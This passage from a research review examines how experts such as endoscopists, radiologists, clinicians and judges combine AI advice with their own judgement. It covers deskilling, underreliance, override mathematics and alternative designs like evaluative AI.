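A larger study found no lasting loss (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, June 2026). The researchers followed 13 endoscopists in Norway through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. They counted the examinations in which the endoscopist found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

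| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced group did better with AI. Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. Pedersen and colleagues point out that they tested people after removing the AI, whereas the Polish endoscopists were still using it on other days. The two results would be consistent if AI makes people less attentive only until they stop using it altogether.

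However, the Norwegian trial could have missed a real loss. For the experienced group, the confidence interval includes a fall of about five percentage points, nearly as large as the one in Poland. This group also gained nothing from the AI, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose anything. And the trial did not count polyps under 5 mm. Sánchez notes that in one randomised trial AI mainly helped endoscopists find small adenomas, so small adenomas may be the ones they would stop noticing. In Poland, too, endoscopists found advanced adenomas about as often as before, though there were too few to be sure.

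The trial doesn't settle whether AI keeps beginners from learning, because it had no group of beginners who never had AI. The less experienced group's detection hardly changed over the about 17 months between the first and last phases, once the researchers allowed for which endoscopist did each examination. They might have improved more by practising without AI, or they might already have learned most of what they were going to learn.

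A Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues followed endoscopists for three years and found that detection without AI held steady, while those who were already good at finding adenomas improved faster. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this a "reassuring signal" in its title. Pedersen and colleagues are more cautious, because people can improve over three years for many reasons, and this improvement could hide a loss caused by AI. Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, says in Scientific American that more studies are needed to confirm that deskilling happens.

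### Skill erosion in an accounting firm

In *The Theory of Technology Dominance* (1998), accounting researchers Vicky Arnold and Steve Sutton argued that people's reliance on a decision aid depends on their experience, the complexity of the task, their familiarity with the aid, and how well its way of working fits their own. They thought an aid works best when the user's expertise is about equal to the expertise built into it. A novice using an expert system can't judge its advice, so the system in effect makes the decision. They predicted that, over the long term, individual professionals would lose skills and the profession's knowledge would stop growing, since that knowledge comes from people working through difficult cases.

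Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues described something like the first effect in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023), a case study of an accounting firm. For years, software had handled the firm's fixed-asset accounting, which includes calculating how much value equipment and buildings lose each year. When the firm stopped using the software, its accountants found they no longer understood the work well enough to do it properly, although they had been responsible for the results all along.

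Rinta-Kahila and colleagues explain this as a vicious circle. As accountants relied more on the software, they became complacent. They were less attentive to what it was doing, stopped keeping up their own knowledge and checked its output less carefully. Their skills declined, which made them rely on it even more. Managers became complacent too, and because the software kept producing acceptable figures, nobody noticed the decline until the software was gone.

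A case study of one firm can't show how common this is or how much skill people lost. Some employees may never have learned the work, in which case they had no skill to lose. The software also did the task itself, while a doctor using a diagnostic AI still examines the patient and makes the decision. Even so, the case shows how a loss of skill can go unnoticed when nobody tests people without the tool.

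### Choosing the kind of help from moment to moment

If people learn little from finished answers, a system could sometimes withhold them. Buçinca and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards which actions work best, to decide how to help participants choose exercise programmes for fictitious patients. For each patient, the system could give a recommendation with an explanation, an explanation alone, help only on request, or no help.

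The program first needed data, so 142 people did the task with randomly chosen help. From their results, it estimated the value *Q* of giving help *a* in situation *s*:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = expected value of [*r* + γ × max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)]

Here *r* is the immediate reward, *s*′ is the next situation, and the last term is the value of the best help *a*′ available then. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The situation included how uncertain the AI was and how much the person enjoyed thinking hard. The program chose the help with the highest *Q*. Withholding an answer might lead to a wrong decision now but still have a higher *Q* than giving it, if withholding it helps the person later.

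The researchers trained some versions to maximise correct decisions and others to maximise learning, which they measured with questions after the help had ended. They compared these versions with fixed kinds of help in two experiments, with 316 and 964 participants. In both, people made significantly better decisions with the version trained for accuracy. In many cases, they also achieved complementary performance, meaning that people and the AI together did better than either did alone.

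Learning was harder to improve. In the first experiment, the learning version taught people significantly more than the accuracy version, but only those who least enjoyed thinking hard. The larger experiment did not repeat the result. Harvard's engineering school, SEAS, described experiments of the same two sizes when it announced the journal publication in 2026, so the announcement doesn't appear to add a new test. The school presents the method as a way to support people's skills as well as their accuracy, but so far there is good evidence only for accuracy.

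Buçinca and colleagues give two likely reasons. The program gets a reward for accuracy after every decision, but learning shows up only in the later questions, so the program gets much less feedback on it. Possibly, too, none of the four kinds of help teaches people reliably, in which case choosing well among them can't improve learning much.

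## When experts reject advice, and when they should follow it

In several of the experiments described so far, people working with an accurate AI did worse than the AI alone, so they must have overruled good advice or never looked at it. If finished answers had simply stopped them from thinking, they would have done about as well as the AI. Physicians using CORA, for instance, kept a wrong answer despite correct advice more often than they gave up a right answer for wrong advice. Underreliance also does more harm as AI improves, because more of the advice that people reject is correct.

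### Radiologists who gave the AI too little weight

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists assess chest X-rays. The radiologists sometimes also saw an AI's estimate of how likely each abnormality was, the patient's clinical history, or both. The AI was a 2019 algorithm that used only the X-ray. The researchers treated the combined opinion of five experienced chest specialists as the correct answer.

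The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When radiologists saw its estimates, the average gap between their estimates and the AI's shrank by 18%. But they became no more accurate on average, and they took about 4% longer. Seeing the clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4%.

The AI's estimates helped when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent, but did harm when it was unsure. To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues modelled how radiologists combined the AI's evidence with their own:

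log-odds with the AI = *b* × strength of the AI's evidence + *d* × log-odds without the AI

Writing probabilities as log-odds lets us add up independent pieces of evidence. Someone who combined the evidence correctly would give a weight of 1 to both the AI's evidence (*b*) and their own (*d*). The radiologists' *d* was 0.88, but their *b* was only 0.26. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of an abnormality at 20%, and the AI then gives an estimate that is four times as likely if the abnormality is present as if it is absent. If the AI's evidence is independent of hers, she should move to 50%. With the radiologists' weights, she would move to about 30%.

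Radiologists also treated the AI's evidence as independent of their own when it wasn't. Suppose 10% of patients have an abnormality. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the chance at 50%, while the AI puts it at 30%. Because 30% is well above 10%, she takes it as further evidence of an abnormality and raises her estimate. But the AI's estimate already reflects the same shadow. If the AI usually gives higher estimates for X-rays that she rates at 50%, its 30% suggests this shadow is less worrying than most, and she should lower her estimate.

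By the researchers' calculations, the way radiologists interpreted the AI's evidence would have moved them in the wrong direction in about 23% of cases, and seeing the AI's estimate made them less accurate in those cases. In another 25%, they moved in the right direction but not far enough, and the AI made them considerably more accurate. In the rest, it made them slightly less accurate on average, so the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

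These radiologists therefore gave the AI too little weight overall, but it still misled them in some cases. Paying them for accuracy made no significant difference, whereas in the maze experiments a larger bonus led people to catch more of the AI's errors. This suggests that the radiologists had trouble combining the AI's opinion with their own, and that trying harder doesn't fix this.

### Rejected alerts in a hospital system

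Radiologists in real hospitals also reject many alerts, at least at first. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed a US health system that introduced an AI for finding pulmonary embolisms (blood clots in the arteries of the lungs). When the AI detected a clot, it moved the scan to the top of the queue and displayed an orange alert. Radiologists rejected 30% of these alerts in the first year and 12% by the second.

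When the AI found no clot, radiologists disagreed only 2% to 3% of the time. Most of these scans show no clot, so even a good AI will be wrong more often when it reports a clot than when it doesn't. The low disagreement rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean that radiologists trusted its negative results more than its alerts.

The fall from 30% to 12% could mean that radiologists learned the AI was usually right, or that they stopped checking it. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues can't tell which, because they had no independent record of which patients had clots. Patient mortality stayed about the same after the AI was introduced, but mortality is a crude measure of how well radiologists handled alerts.

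Rejecting an alert isn't a reliable sign of careful checking. The researchers recorded how often radiologists hovered the mouse over the AI's alerts before signing their reports and divided the radiologists into four groups.

| Average share of alerts hovered over | Agreement when the AI reported a clot |
|---|---|
| 8% | 81% |
| 18% | 88% |
| 26% | 91% |
| 45% | 81% |

The group that looked least often and the group that looked most often rejected about the same share of alerts. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that the first group was bypassing the AI, while the second was finding reasons to disagree with it. Someone who saw only the rejection rates couldn't tell the two groups apart.

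Follow-up scans give a little evidence about whether the radiologist or the AI was right. The published figures imply that 26 patients had another scan within 30 days of a radiologist rejecting an alert. On the later scan, the radiologist and the AI agreed that 17 patients had no clot and that eight had one. Those eight may already have had the clot at the first scan or developed it afterwards.

The study also reports that when a radiologist had diagnosed a clot against the AI's advice, radiologist and AI both found no clot on 54% of follow-up scans. The original diagnoses may still have been right, because treatment may have cleared the clots. Even when both had found a clot on the first scan, both found one again on only 36% of follow-up scans.

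### Accepting part of the advice

Treatment advice is harder to judge because often nobody knows the best treatment, even afterwards. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023) asked 24 intensive-care clinicians to think aloud while deciding how to treat four sepsis patients from old records, three of them with AI advice. The AI had learned from past patients which doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) seemed to reduce deaths. The researchers chose moments when its advice differed from what clinicians usually did.

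Clinicians chose the AI's recommended combination 42% of the time when they saw its advice and 33% when they didn't. With so few decisions, that difference could easily be due to chance. Explanations led clinicians to rate the AI as more useful, but not to follow it more often.

| Pattern | Clinicians | How they used the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 7 | It never affected their decisions |
| Negotiate | 12 | They often adopted some parts and rejected or postponed others |
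| Consider | 3 | They accepted or rejected it as a whole |
| Rely | 2 | They accepted at least part of it every time |

Clinicians who didn't follow the advice sometimes still thought about it. One said it "made me question more than I would've" but still gave fluids as planned. This clinician engaged with the AI without relying on it, which a record of final decisions would not show.

In 14 of their 36 decisions with the AI, the negotiators agreed with it about fluids or about vasopressors, but not both. One clinician accepted that a patient might need a vasopressor but wanted to try fluids first and wait a couple of hours. Counting only complete agreement would make these decisions rejections. These decisions are also hard to evaluate, because the AI had estimated the benefit of a different combination of doses from the one the patient would get. Advice can also have a partial effect when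 it doesn't name a single plan. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), clinicians moved towards treatments that an AI had listed as options.

The clinicians who ignored the AI relied on it too little only if its advice was good, and nobody had tested that advice prospectively on patients. Critics had already objected that its recommendations often conflicted with bedside clinicians' understanding of sepsis.

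### A judge who was better than the algorithm

An experiment in a court shows that accepting more of an algorithm's advice can make decisions worse. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and Huang, 2024) analyses the experiment, in which a judge received a risk assessment in randomly chosen cases. The judge decided whether to require defendants to pay cash bail before their trial. The researchers evaluated these decisions by what defendants would have done without cash bail. They couldn't observe this for everyone, so they used the random assignment to compare the accuracy of decisions made with and without the assessment.

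The risk assessments did not make the judge's decisions more accurate. Replacing the judge with the risk score, or with an LLM available at the time, would have made the decisions less accurate, so deferring completely to either would have been a mistake. However, the result covers only one judge, and current LLMs are much more capable.

Risk scores seem to have had little influence on courts more generally. Dyevre (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed the research and concluded that AI aids have so far had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions. That is a failure only if the scores contain useful information that judges don't already have.

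### How good an override has to be

We can calculate when overruling an AI improves decisions. Suppose the AI is right in a share *a* of cases. An expert wrongly overrides a share *q* of its right answers and corrects a share *p* of its wrong ones. Together they are right in this share of cases:

joint accuracy = *a*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *a*)*p*

The expert does better than the AI alone only if (1 − *a*)*p* is greater than *aq*, which means *p* must be more than *a* ÷ (1 − *a*) times *q*.

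| AI's accuracy | *p* must be more than | Highest *q* at which an expert who corrects every error breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 × *q* | 100% |
| 80% | 4 × *q* | 25% |
| 90% | 9 × *q* | 11% |
| 95% | 19 × *q* | 5% |
| 99% | 99 × *q* | 1% |

If the AI is right 90% of the time, a doctor who overrides 5% of its right answers has to correct more than 45% of its errors to be more accurate than the AI alone. If she overrides 12% of its right answers, she can't beat it even by correcting every error.

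The physicians in the CORA study did not meet this standard. CORA was right 87.5% of the time, so they needed a *p* more than seven times as large as *q*. They corrected 31 of its 92 wrong answers, a *p* of 34%, but ended up with a wrong answer in 67 of the 644 cases where it was right, a *q* of 10%. Their *p* was just over three times their *q*, and they made 36 fewer correct decisions than if they had always followed CORA.

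In the study by Choudhury and colleagues, participants, most of them nurses, rejected 50% of wrong recommendations and 16% of correct ones. Even if they had found the right answer every time they rejected a wrong recommendation, overriding the AI would have improved overall accuracy only if the AI was right less than about 75% of the time. The AI in the study was right only 48% of the time, and participants might have rejected less advice from a more accurate one, so these rejection rates may not hold for a different AI.

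Experienced people aren't necessarily better at overriding AI advice. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians diagnosed ear diseases from images before and after seeing an AI's recommendation. The table shows what they did when their first diagnosis differed from the AI's.

| Clinicians | Rejected the recommendation | Final diagnosis right after rejecting it |
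|---|---|---|
| Professors | 34% (26 of 76) | 42% (11 of 26) |
| Senior residents | 16% (30 of 187) | 47% (14 of 30) |
| Junior residents | 20% (48 of 236) | 17% (8 of 48) |

Professors rejected the AI's advice about twice as often as senior residents, but both groups were correct at about the same rate when they did. Junior residents were usually wrong when they rejected it. Across all three groups, 96% of final diagnoses were correct when clinicians accepted the recommendation and 32% when they rejected it. That gap doesn't measure how much harm the rejections did, because people are more likely to disagree about hard images, and the AI may have been wrong on some of them.

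The formula also treats all mistakes as equally serious, but in the chest X-ray experiment, radiologists' treatment decisions implied that they considered a false alarm about half as bad as a missed abnormality. Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time both when it reports an abnormality and when it reports none. Under the radiologists' weighting, overriding a reported abnormality is worthwhile only if *p* is more than 18 times *q*, because a wrong override means missing an abnormality. Overriding an all-clear is worthwhile if *p* is more than 4.5 times *q*.

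### From mixed teams to an AI working alone

An influential meta-analysis, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), found the pattern we would expect from this formula. It combined more than 300 results from over 100 experiments. On average, people working with AI did 0.23 standard deviations worse (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. The combination beat both when people were better than the AI, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

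This comparison sets a high standard. If a hospital's doctors improve from 70% to 80% by using an AI that scores 85% alone, that is a large improvement, but the combination would count as a loss in the meta-analysis. The hospital would also need to know in advance whether its doctors or the AI would do better alone. These experiments used older AI systems, so the results are a guide to how people combine advice with their own judgement, but not to how often current AI is right.

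More recent trials with LLMs have had similar results. *AI Consilium* describes a trial by Goh and colleagues on managing patients' care. Physicians with GPT-4 scored higher than those without it but took longer, and they did not clearly outperform GPT-4 alone. In the 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, physicians saw the AI's assessment either before or after making their own. Both arrangements improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources, but neither was clearly better than the AI alone.

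In October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* that found a much larger gap between AI and physicians. Its system, MAI-DxO, works through a case step by step by simulating a panel of clinical experts (Revell (2026), *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*). The system and a group of generalist physicians diagnosed simulated patients by asking questions and ordering tests. According to WFMD's *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026), the system was right in 83% of complex cases. Revell reports that it was more than twice as accurate as the physicians on such cases, so their accuracy would be below about 42%.

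International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO also chose tests with a lower estimated cost. The system therefore did much of the information gathering that Zhang and Reicherts want AI to help people with, rather than only naming a disease from a complete case history.

These figures compare the AI with physicians and don't show how well physicians would do with its advice. To improve on an AI that is right 83% of the time, physicians would need *p* to be almost five times *q*. If they corrected 34% of its errors, the same share as in the CORA study, they would have to keep wrong overrides below about 7% of its right answers. Correcting 34% may well be optimistic, since the cases the AI gets wrong are probably hard for physicians too.

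The comparison put the physicians at a disadvantage in one respect, because a generalist would normally ask a specialist about a very unusual patient. A simulation also leaves out some of a doctor's work, such as examining the patient and noticing when their appearance doesn't match their account.

### Deferring more, or keeping experts for unfamiliar cases

One conclusion from these results is that experts should defer to AI more, and in some cases shouldn't be involved at all. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best way to divide chest X-rays between the AI alone, a radiologist alone and a radiologist with the AI. They assigned each X-ray based on the AI's estimate for it, and assumed that a radiologist costs $10 per patient.

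If missing an abnormality costs less than about $100, the AI should decide almost every case. As that cost rises, radiologists should decide more cases, up to about 51%, mostly those where the AI is unsure. The division of cases that leads to the fewest costly mistakes would also save about $4.90 per patient compared with having radiologists read every case without AI. Few cases should go to a radiologist who can see the AI's estimate, because radiologists combined it so poorly with their own information. If they combined the two correctly, many more cases should be handled this way.

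This division avoids the checking problem, since the AI's decisions need no review and radiologists read their own cases without a suggestion on the screen. But it assumes radiologists would read the hard cases as well as they did in the experiment. They might work differently if they knew the AI had found every case they received difficult. The calculation also handles one abnormality at a time, but an X-ray can show several.

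The case for following the AI's advice also depends on its estimates being as informative for new patients as for those in the experiment. This is the main reason to conclude instead that experts should keep their skills and their authority for cases the AI was not tested on. An AI's accuracy is an average, and it can be much lower for a rare disease, a new scanner or a different hospital. The Epic Sepsis Model's high error rate became known only after hundreds of hospitals had adopted the model.

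Suppose an AI is right in 95% of familiar cases and 50% of unfamiliar ones, and 10% of cases are unfamiliar. A doctor corrects 60% of its errors but overrides 20% of its right answers.

| Who decides | Right decisions per 100 patients |
|---|---|
| The AI alone | 90.5 |
| The AI, but the doctor reviews unfamiliar cases | 92.5 |
| The AI, but the doctor reviews every case | 78.1 |

The doctor improves the results by saving her doubts for unfamiliar patients, but applying the same doubts to everyone makes the results much worse. The two conclusions are therefore compatible as long as someone can recognise the unfamiliar cases. An AI's confidence helps with this only if it falls on those cases, and a doctor can recognise them only if she knows what ordinary cases look like. She may lose that knowledge if she stops reading ordinary cases, though the evidence on skill loss is still unsettled.

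### Advice from a colleague

Some of these problems may come from advice in general more than from AI. A specialist who writes "this is sepsis, start antibiotics" also gives a doctor a finished answer. *Doctors Trust AI Consultation Advice as Much as Human Advice, Study Finds* (2026) describes a randomised study in which internal medicine faculty rated AI-generated consultation advice as highly as advice from human specialists. They adopted the recommendations at nearly the same rate whether they thought the source was AI or human.

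If that result holds more widely, it counts against the idea that doctors are especially inclined to trust or distrust advice from machines. End-to-end recommendations could still cause harm, because a finished answer could narrow a doctor's search or sway her judgement whether it comes from an AI or a colleague. To test the effect of giving a finished answer, researchers would have to compare it with other kinds of help from the same source.

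Advice from an AI tool and advice from a colleague can also differ in safety even when experts adopt both at the same rate. Choudhury and colleagues point out that a colleague shares responsibility for the decision and can clarify what they meant. An AI tool can also give the same wrong advice in every hospital that uses it, whereas one specialist's mistakes affect far fewer patients.

### Juries and regulators

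Doctors also have to consider the legal consequences of disagreeing with an AI and being wrong. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports on mock-jury experiments led by Michael Bernstein of Brown University. In one case a radiologist had missed a brain bleed, and in another a lung cancer. Jurors were more likely to side with the patient if an AI had flagged the problem (72.9% did for the bleed and 78.7% for the cancer) than if the AI had missed it too. Fewer sided with the patient when they also learned how often the AI made mistakes.

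Jurors may be right to fault a radiologist who dismisses a correct warning, because the warning was an extra chance to find the problem. But juries rarely hear about radiologists who dismiss false alarms, since they are unlikely to be sued. The legal risk discourages good overrides of AI warnings along with bad ones. Bernstein worries that radiologists will protect themselves by ordering unnecessary scans. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues mention liability as a possible reason radiologists came to reject fewer of the AI's alerts.

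Few legal precedents exist so far. In November 2026, the American Medical Association called for laws to protect clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. It also wants AI companies to carry liability insurance and disclose how their products perform. Performance figures might help in court as well as in the clinic, given how jurors responded to error rates.

Regulators have worried mainly about the opposite problem, that people will follow AI too readily. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of automation bias and can disregard or override the output. US federal law exempts decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, professionals can review the basis for its recommendations and so don't have to rely mainly on them. The Food and Drug Administration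 explains how it applies this law in its guidance on decision support. The exemption doesn't cover software that analyses medical images, such as the mammography tools described earlier.

The power to override an AI protects patients only if people use it well. The physicians in the CORA study could review the AI's sources and reject any of its answers, as these rules intend, but their disagreements with it did more harm than good. A hospital could check whether this is true of its own staff by recording each override and later checking who was right. It would also need to check a sample of cases where staff agreed with the AI, because those include the AI errors that staff missed.

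## Support for the steps before the decision

Experts are often poor at judging finished answers, so an AI might be more useful earlier in a decision. It could find the part of an image worth examining, suggest the next test or point out a weakness in the expert's own plan. Researchers have built tools for each of these tasks, and a few have compared them with plain recommendations. The results are mixed, and in the largest comparison involving physicians, plain recommendations did better.

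### Evidence for and against the user's own idea

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, uses two imaginary friends to argue for a different design. Bluster always tells you what to do and why, even when unsure. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing, then gives you the evidence for and against it. Miller thinks most decision support resembles Bluster and should resemble Prudence. When Miller asked the audience at a talk which friend they would prefer, three of more than 100 people chose Bluster.

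Miller calls the Prudence-like design "evaluative AI." The tool may narrow the options to a few likely ones, but it doesn't normally recommend one. The user picks an option, sees the evidence for and against it, and can then do the same with any other. An ordinary explanation supports the AI's recommendation, so it offers little help to someone who suspects that another answer is right. Miller has the same objection to cognitive forcing, which delays the recommendation but still provides evidence only about that answer.

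The proposal draws on research finding that experts tend to narrow the options by intuition and then test the remaining ones. Miller cites Rudolph's study of trainee anaesthetists, in which those who fixated on their first idea did poorly and those who kept an open mind about every option did little better. The trainees who did best jumped to an early conclusion and then looked for evidence against it.

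Rudolph's finding supports showing people the evidence against an idea. But it also suggests that starting from an answer isn't harmful as long as people test it. If so, the worry about recommendations depends on whether people test a computer's answer as hard as their own.

### One skin lesion with two kinds of tool

Miller's example is a tool for diagnosing skin lesions, with seven possible diagnoses. The lesion's position on the patient's back, its colour, some scarring and occasional bleeding suggest basal cell carcinoma, a common cancer that rarely spreads. Its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour count against that diagnosis. Suppose the lesion is a melanoma, a much more dangerous cancer, but the AI's top prediction is basal cell carcinoma.

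| Step | With a recommendation | With evaluative AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The doctor reads "basal cell carcinoma" and the four findings that support it. | The doctor sees three likely diagnoses highlighted, including melanoma, and chooses which to examine first. |
| 2 | She checks that the lesion has those four findings, and it does. | She chooses basal cell carcinoma and reads four findings for it and three against. |
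| 3 | She has to think of melanoma herself and remember what would point to it. | She asks about melanoma and sees that the asymmetry and the colour change support it. |
| 4 | She weighs the two diagnoses without further help. | She compares the two lists and adds what the tool doesn't know, such as a family history of melanoma. |
| 5 | She accepts the recommendation or overrules it. | She makes a diagnosis, or takes a biopsy because the evidence conflicts. |

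The doctor could easily stop after step 2 with the recommendation, because everything on the screen fits. She could also stop there with evaluative AI, but she would already have seen three reasons for doubt.

Evaluative AI gives a doctor more to read and leaves out useful information about which diagnosis the AI rates most likely. Suppose the AI's first choice is right in 90% of cases and its shortlist of three contains the right diagnosis in 98%. A doctor who always chooses from the shortlist must pick correctly in about 92% of the cases where the right diagnosis is on it (0.90 ÷ 0.98) to match the accuracy of the AI's first choice. A shortlist that omits the right diagnosis may also make her less likely to think of it.

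*Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a working tool of this kind, which shows the evidence for and against different skin cancer diagnoses. It uses a measure called the weight of evidence:

weight of a finding = log (probability of the finding with this diagnosis ÷ probability of the finding with any other diagnosis)

Suppose 30% of basal cell carcinomas have scarring, compared with 10% of other lesions. The weight of scarring is then log 3, or about +1.1, which supports the diagnosis. If 20% of basal cell carcinomas are asymmetric, compared with 60% of other lesions, asymmetry has a weight of about −1.1, and the two findings cancel out.

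If the findings are independent, a user can add up their weights to see how far the evidence should move her towards or away from a diagnosis. But if she does this for every diagnosis, she has more or less reconstructed the AI's recommendation. Hiding the recommendation therefore doesn't make her independent of the AI, and wrong weights can mislead her in the same way as a wrong recommendation.

### Whether people use the evidence

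In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) asked people to classify house prices as low, medium or high from six features. People made more accurate decisions with evaluative AI than with recommendations or with explanations alone. They also relied on the AI less, though underreliance was slightly higher than with recommendations.

A preregistered experiment, *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024), had a different result. Participants recruited online saw 20 facts about each of four people and estimated the probability that each person earned more than the median income. One group had no AI. Each of the other groups had a recommendation, evidence, both, or evaluative AI, which showed the evidence for and against only when participants clicked a button.

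In Kornowicz's study, participants estimated the probability that a person earned more than the median. Evaluative AI did not significantly improve their estimates, and they engaged only superficially with the evidence. Kornowicz scored the estimates by squared error, so lower is better. An estimate of 80% scores 0.04 if the person does earn more than the median and 0.64 if not. Participants received a fixed £3 and could earn up to £6 more for accurate estimates.

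The two experiments differed in several ways that could explain this. Le and colleagues showed some evidence from the start, whereas Kornowicz's participants had to ask for it and had more than three times as many facts to read about each case. Le and colleagues also had no group without AI, so their result shows only that evaluative AI did better than other AI designs.

Miller had warned that people who ignore explanations might ignore evidence too. That would fit the cost-benefit account of checking, since reading two lists takes effort and people may expect little from it. But neither experiment was a good test of how the proposal would work for experts, because someone guessing a stranger's income may have no idea worth testing, while a doctor usually has some idea of what is wrong with a patient and can look for evidence about it.

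### Where to look, and what to test next

Other tools help with a particular step that experts find slow or difficult. A pathologist looking for cancer has to search a huge digital image for structures that may be tiny. *Rapid Assisted Visual Search* (Lindvall and Lundström, 2021) describes an AI tool that directs pathologists to regions worth examining and leaves the decision to them. In a test with six pathologists, the tool saved time without lowering the quality of their assessments, and their trust in it grew gradually.

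A harmless region suggested by the AI takes the pathologist only a moment to check, but the pathologist may never look at a region with cancer that the AI misses. AI marks on mammograms carry the same risk. Six pathologists are too few to show how often pathologists would overlook cancer this way. Linköping University notes that Martin Lindvall worked for Sectra, a medical technology company, while doing this research.

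In *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) began by interviewing five physicians and a nurse about why they disliked the Epic Sepsis Model, which all six had used. They asked each clinician to recall a recent case.

The clinicians described four stages: forming hypotheses, gathering data, testing the hypotheses and deciding. The Epic tool's alarm helps only with the decision. By then the clinicians already had a view, and they saw the tool as useless or even an intimidating competitor. Their main difficulty came before the decision. Sepsis can kill within hours, but a blood culture takes at least eight, so they have to act on incomplete information.

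The researchers therefore built SepsisLab, which estimates the patient's risk now and over the next few hours and shows how uncertain each estimate is. It also suggests which missing laboratory tests would reduce that uncertainty most. A simplified example shows the idea. Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of sepsis, and two tests are available:

| | High in patients with sepsis | High in patients without sepsis | Chance of sepsis after a high result | Chance of sepsis after a low result |
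|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test A | 80% | 20% | 80% | 20% |
| Test B | 60% | 40% | 60% | 40% |

Test A leaves less doubt whatever the result, so the tool would suggest it. The doctor still has to order the test, interpret it and decide on treatment.

Six clinicians who tried SepsisLab liked it and thought of it more as a collaborator. But the researchers didn't measure whether it improved diagnoses or reduced overreliance. A suggested test is also a recommendation, which a doctor can accept without thinking. A test that reduces the AI's uncertainty may not answer the doctor's question. It might narrow the estimated risk of sepsis, for instance, without showing where the infection is.

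### Comments on an investor's own plan

In *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself*, Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared AI recommendations with feedback on the user's own reasoning. They asked 21 people, most of whom had invested in funds, to build a diversified portfolio for a cautious 40-year-old. Participants chose from 31 funds on a simulated trading platform, first without AI and then with each of two assistants in random order.

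When participants pressed a button, RecommendAI suggested funds to buy or sell. With ExtendAI, participants wrote down their plan and reasons, and the system returned the text with comments added, for example that two of the chosen funds overlapped. The researchers instructed ExtendAI not to recommend specific funds, though in early tests it occasionally did.

| | RecommendAI | ExtendAI |
|---|---|---|
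| Average increase in the number of countries in the portfolio | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| Average number of trades | 6.0 | 5.2 |
| Funds that participants looked at | 12.9 | 19.7 |
| Average time | 8.6 minutes | 17.5 minutes |
| Mental effort, on a scale to 100 | 52.5 | 57.0 |
| Participants who said it gave them new insights | 67% | 52% |
| Participants who preferred it | 11 | 10 |

Zhang and Reicherts cite these results as a sign that feedback helped people improve their portfolios in a more targeted way, with fewer trades. The evidence is thin, because they ran no significance tests and the gains varied widely between participants. If the gains with the two assistants were unrelated, the standard error of the 0.7-country difference would be about 1.6 countries. Portfolios also became more evenly spread across countries with ExtendAI, but slightly more evenly spread across industries with RecommendAI.

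People looked at about seven fewer funds with RecommendAI, which fits the idea that a ready answer narrows the search. They took 45% of their trades directly from its suggestions. With ExtendAI, 23% of trades differed from the original plan.

With RecommendAI, 86% of participants were confident in their decisions, but only 43% were satisfied once they saw how the portfolio had performed. With ExtendAI, 67% were confident and 67% were satisfied. Reicherts and colleagues suggest that the gap with RecommendAI may be a form of overreliance. But the later prices were invented, and a sound investment can still lose money over two years, so disappointment is weak evidence of a bad decision.

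The even split in preferences contrasts with the vote at Miller's talk, where almost everyone chose Prudence. People may like the idea of an assistant that questions them more than they like answering its questions. Writing the plan took more than eight minutes on average, which accounts for most of the extra time, and some participants found it hard to put vague ideas into words. Others valued having to think. One participant complained of having followed RecommendAI "without thinking too much about it", while another reported reflecting more with RecommendAI than with ExtendAI.

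Feedback can also come too late. Participants who had already worked out a detailed plan got little from ExtendAI. Some admitted dismissing its comments because they were already committed, and others looked for sentences that confirmed their strategy. ExtendAI seemed to help most when people had a rough idea but were still making up their minds.

### Before or after the physician's own diagnosis

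In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues randomly assigned 70 US physicians to see an AI's assessment either before or after making their own. The AI was a version of GPT-4 instructed to compare its diagnoses with the physician's, list where they agreed and disagreed, and criticise both.

| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with conventional resources | 75% |
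| AI after the physician's assessment | 82% |
| AI before the physician's assessment | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

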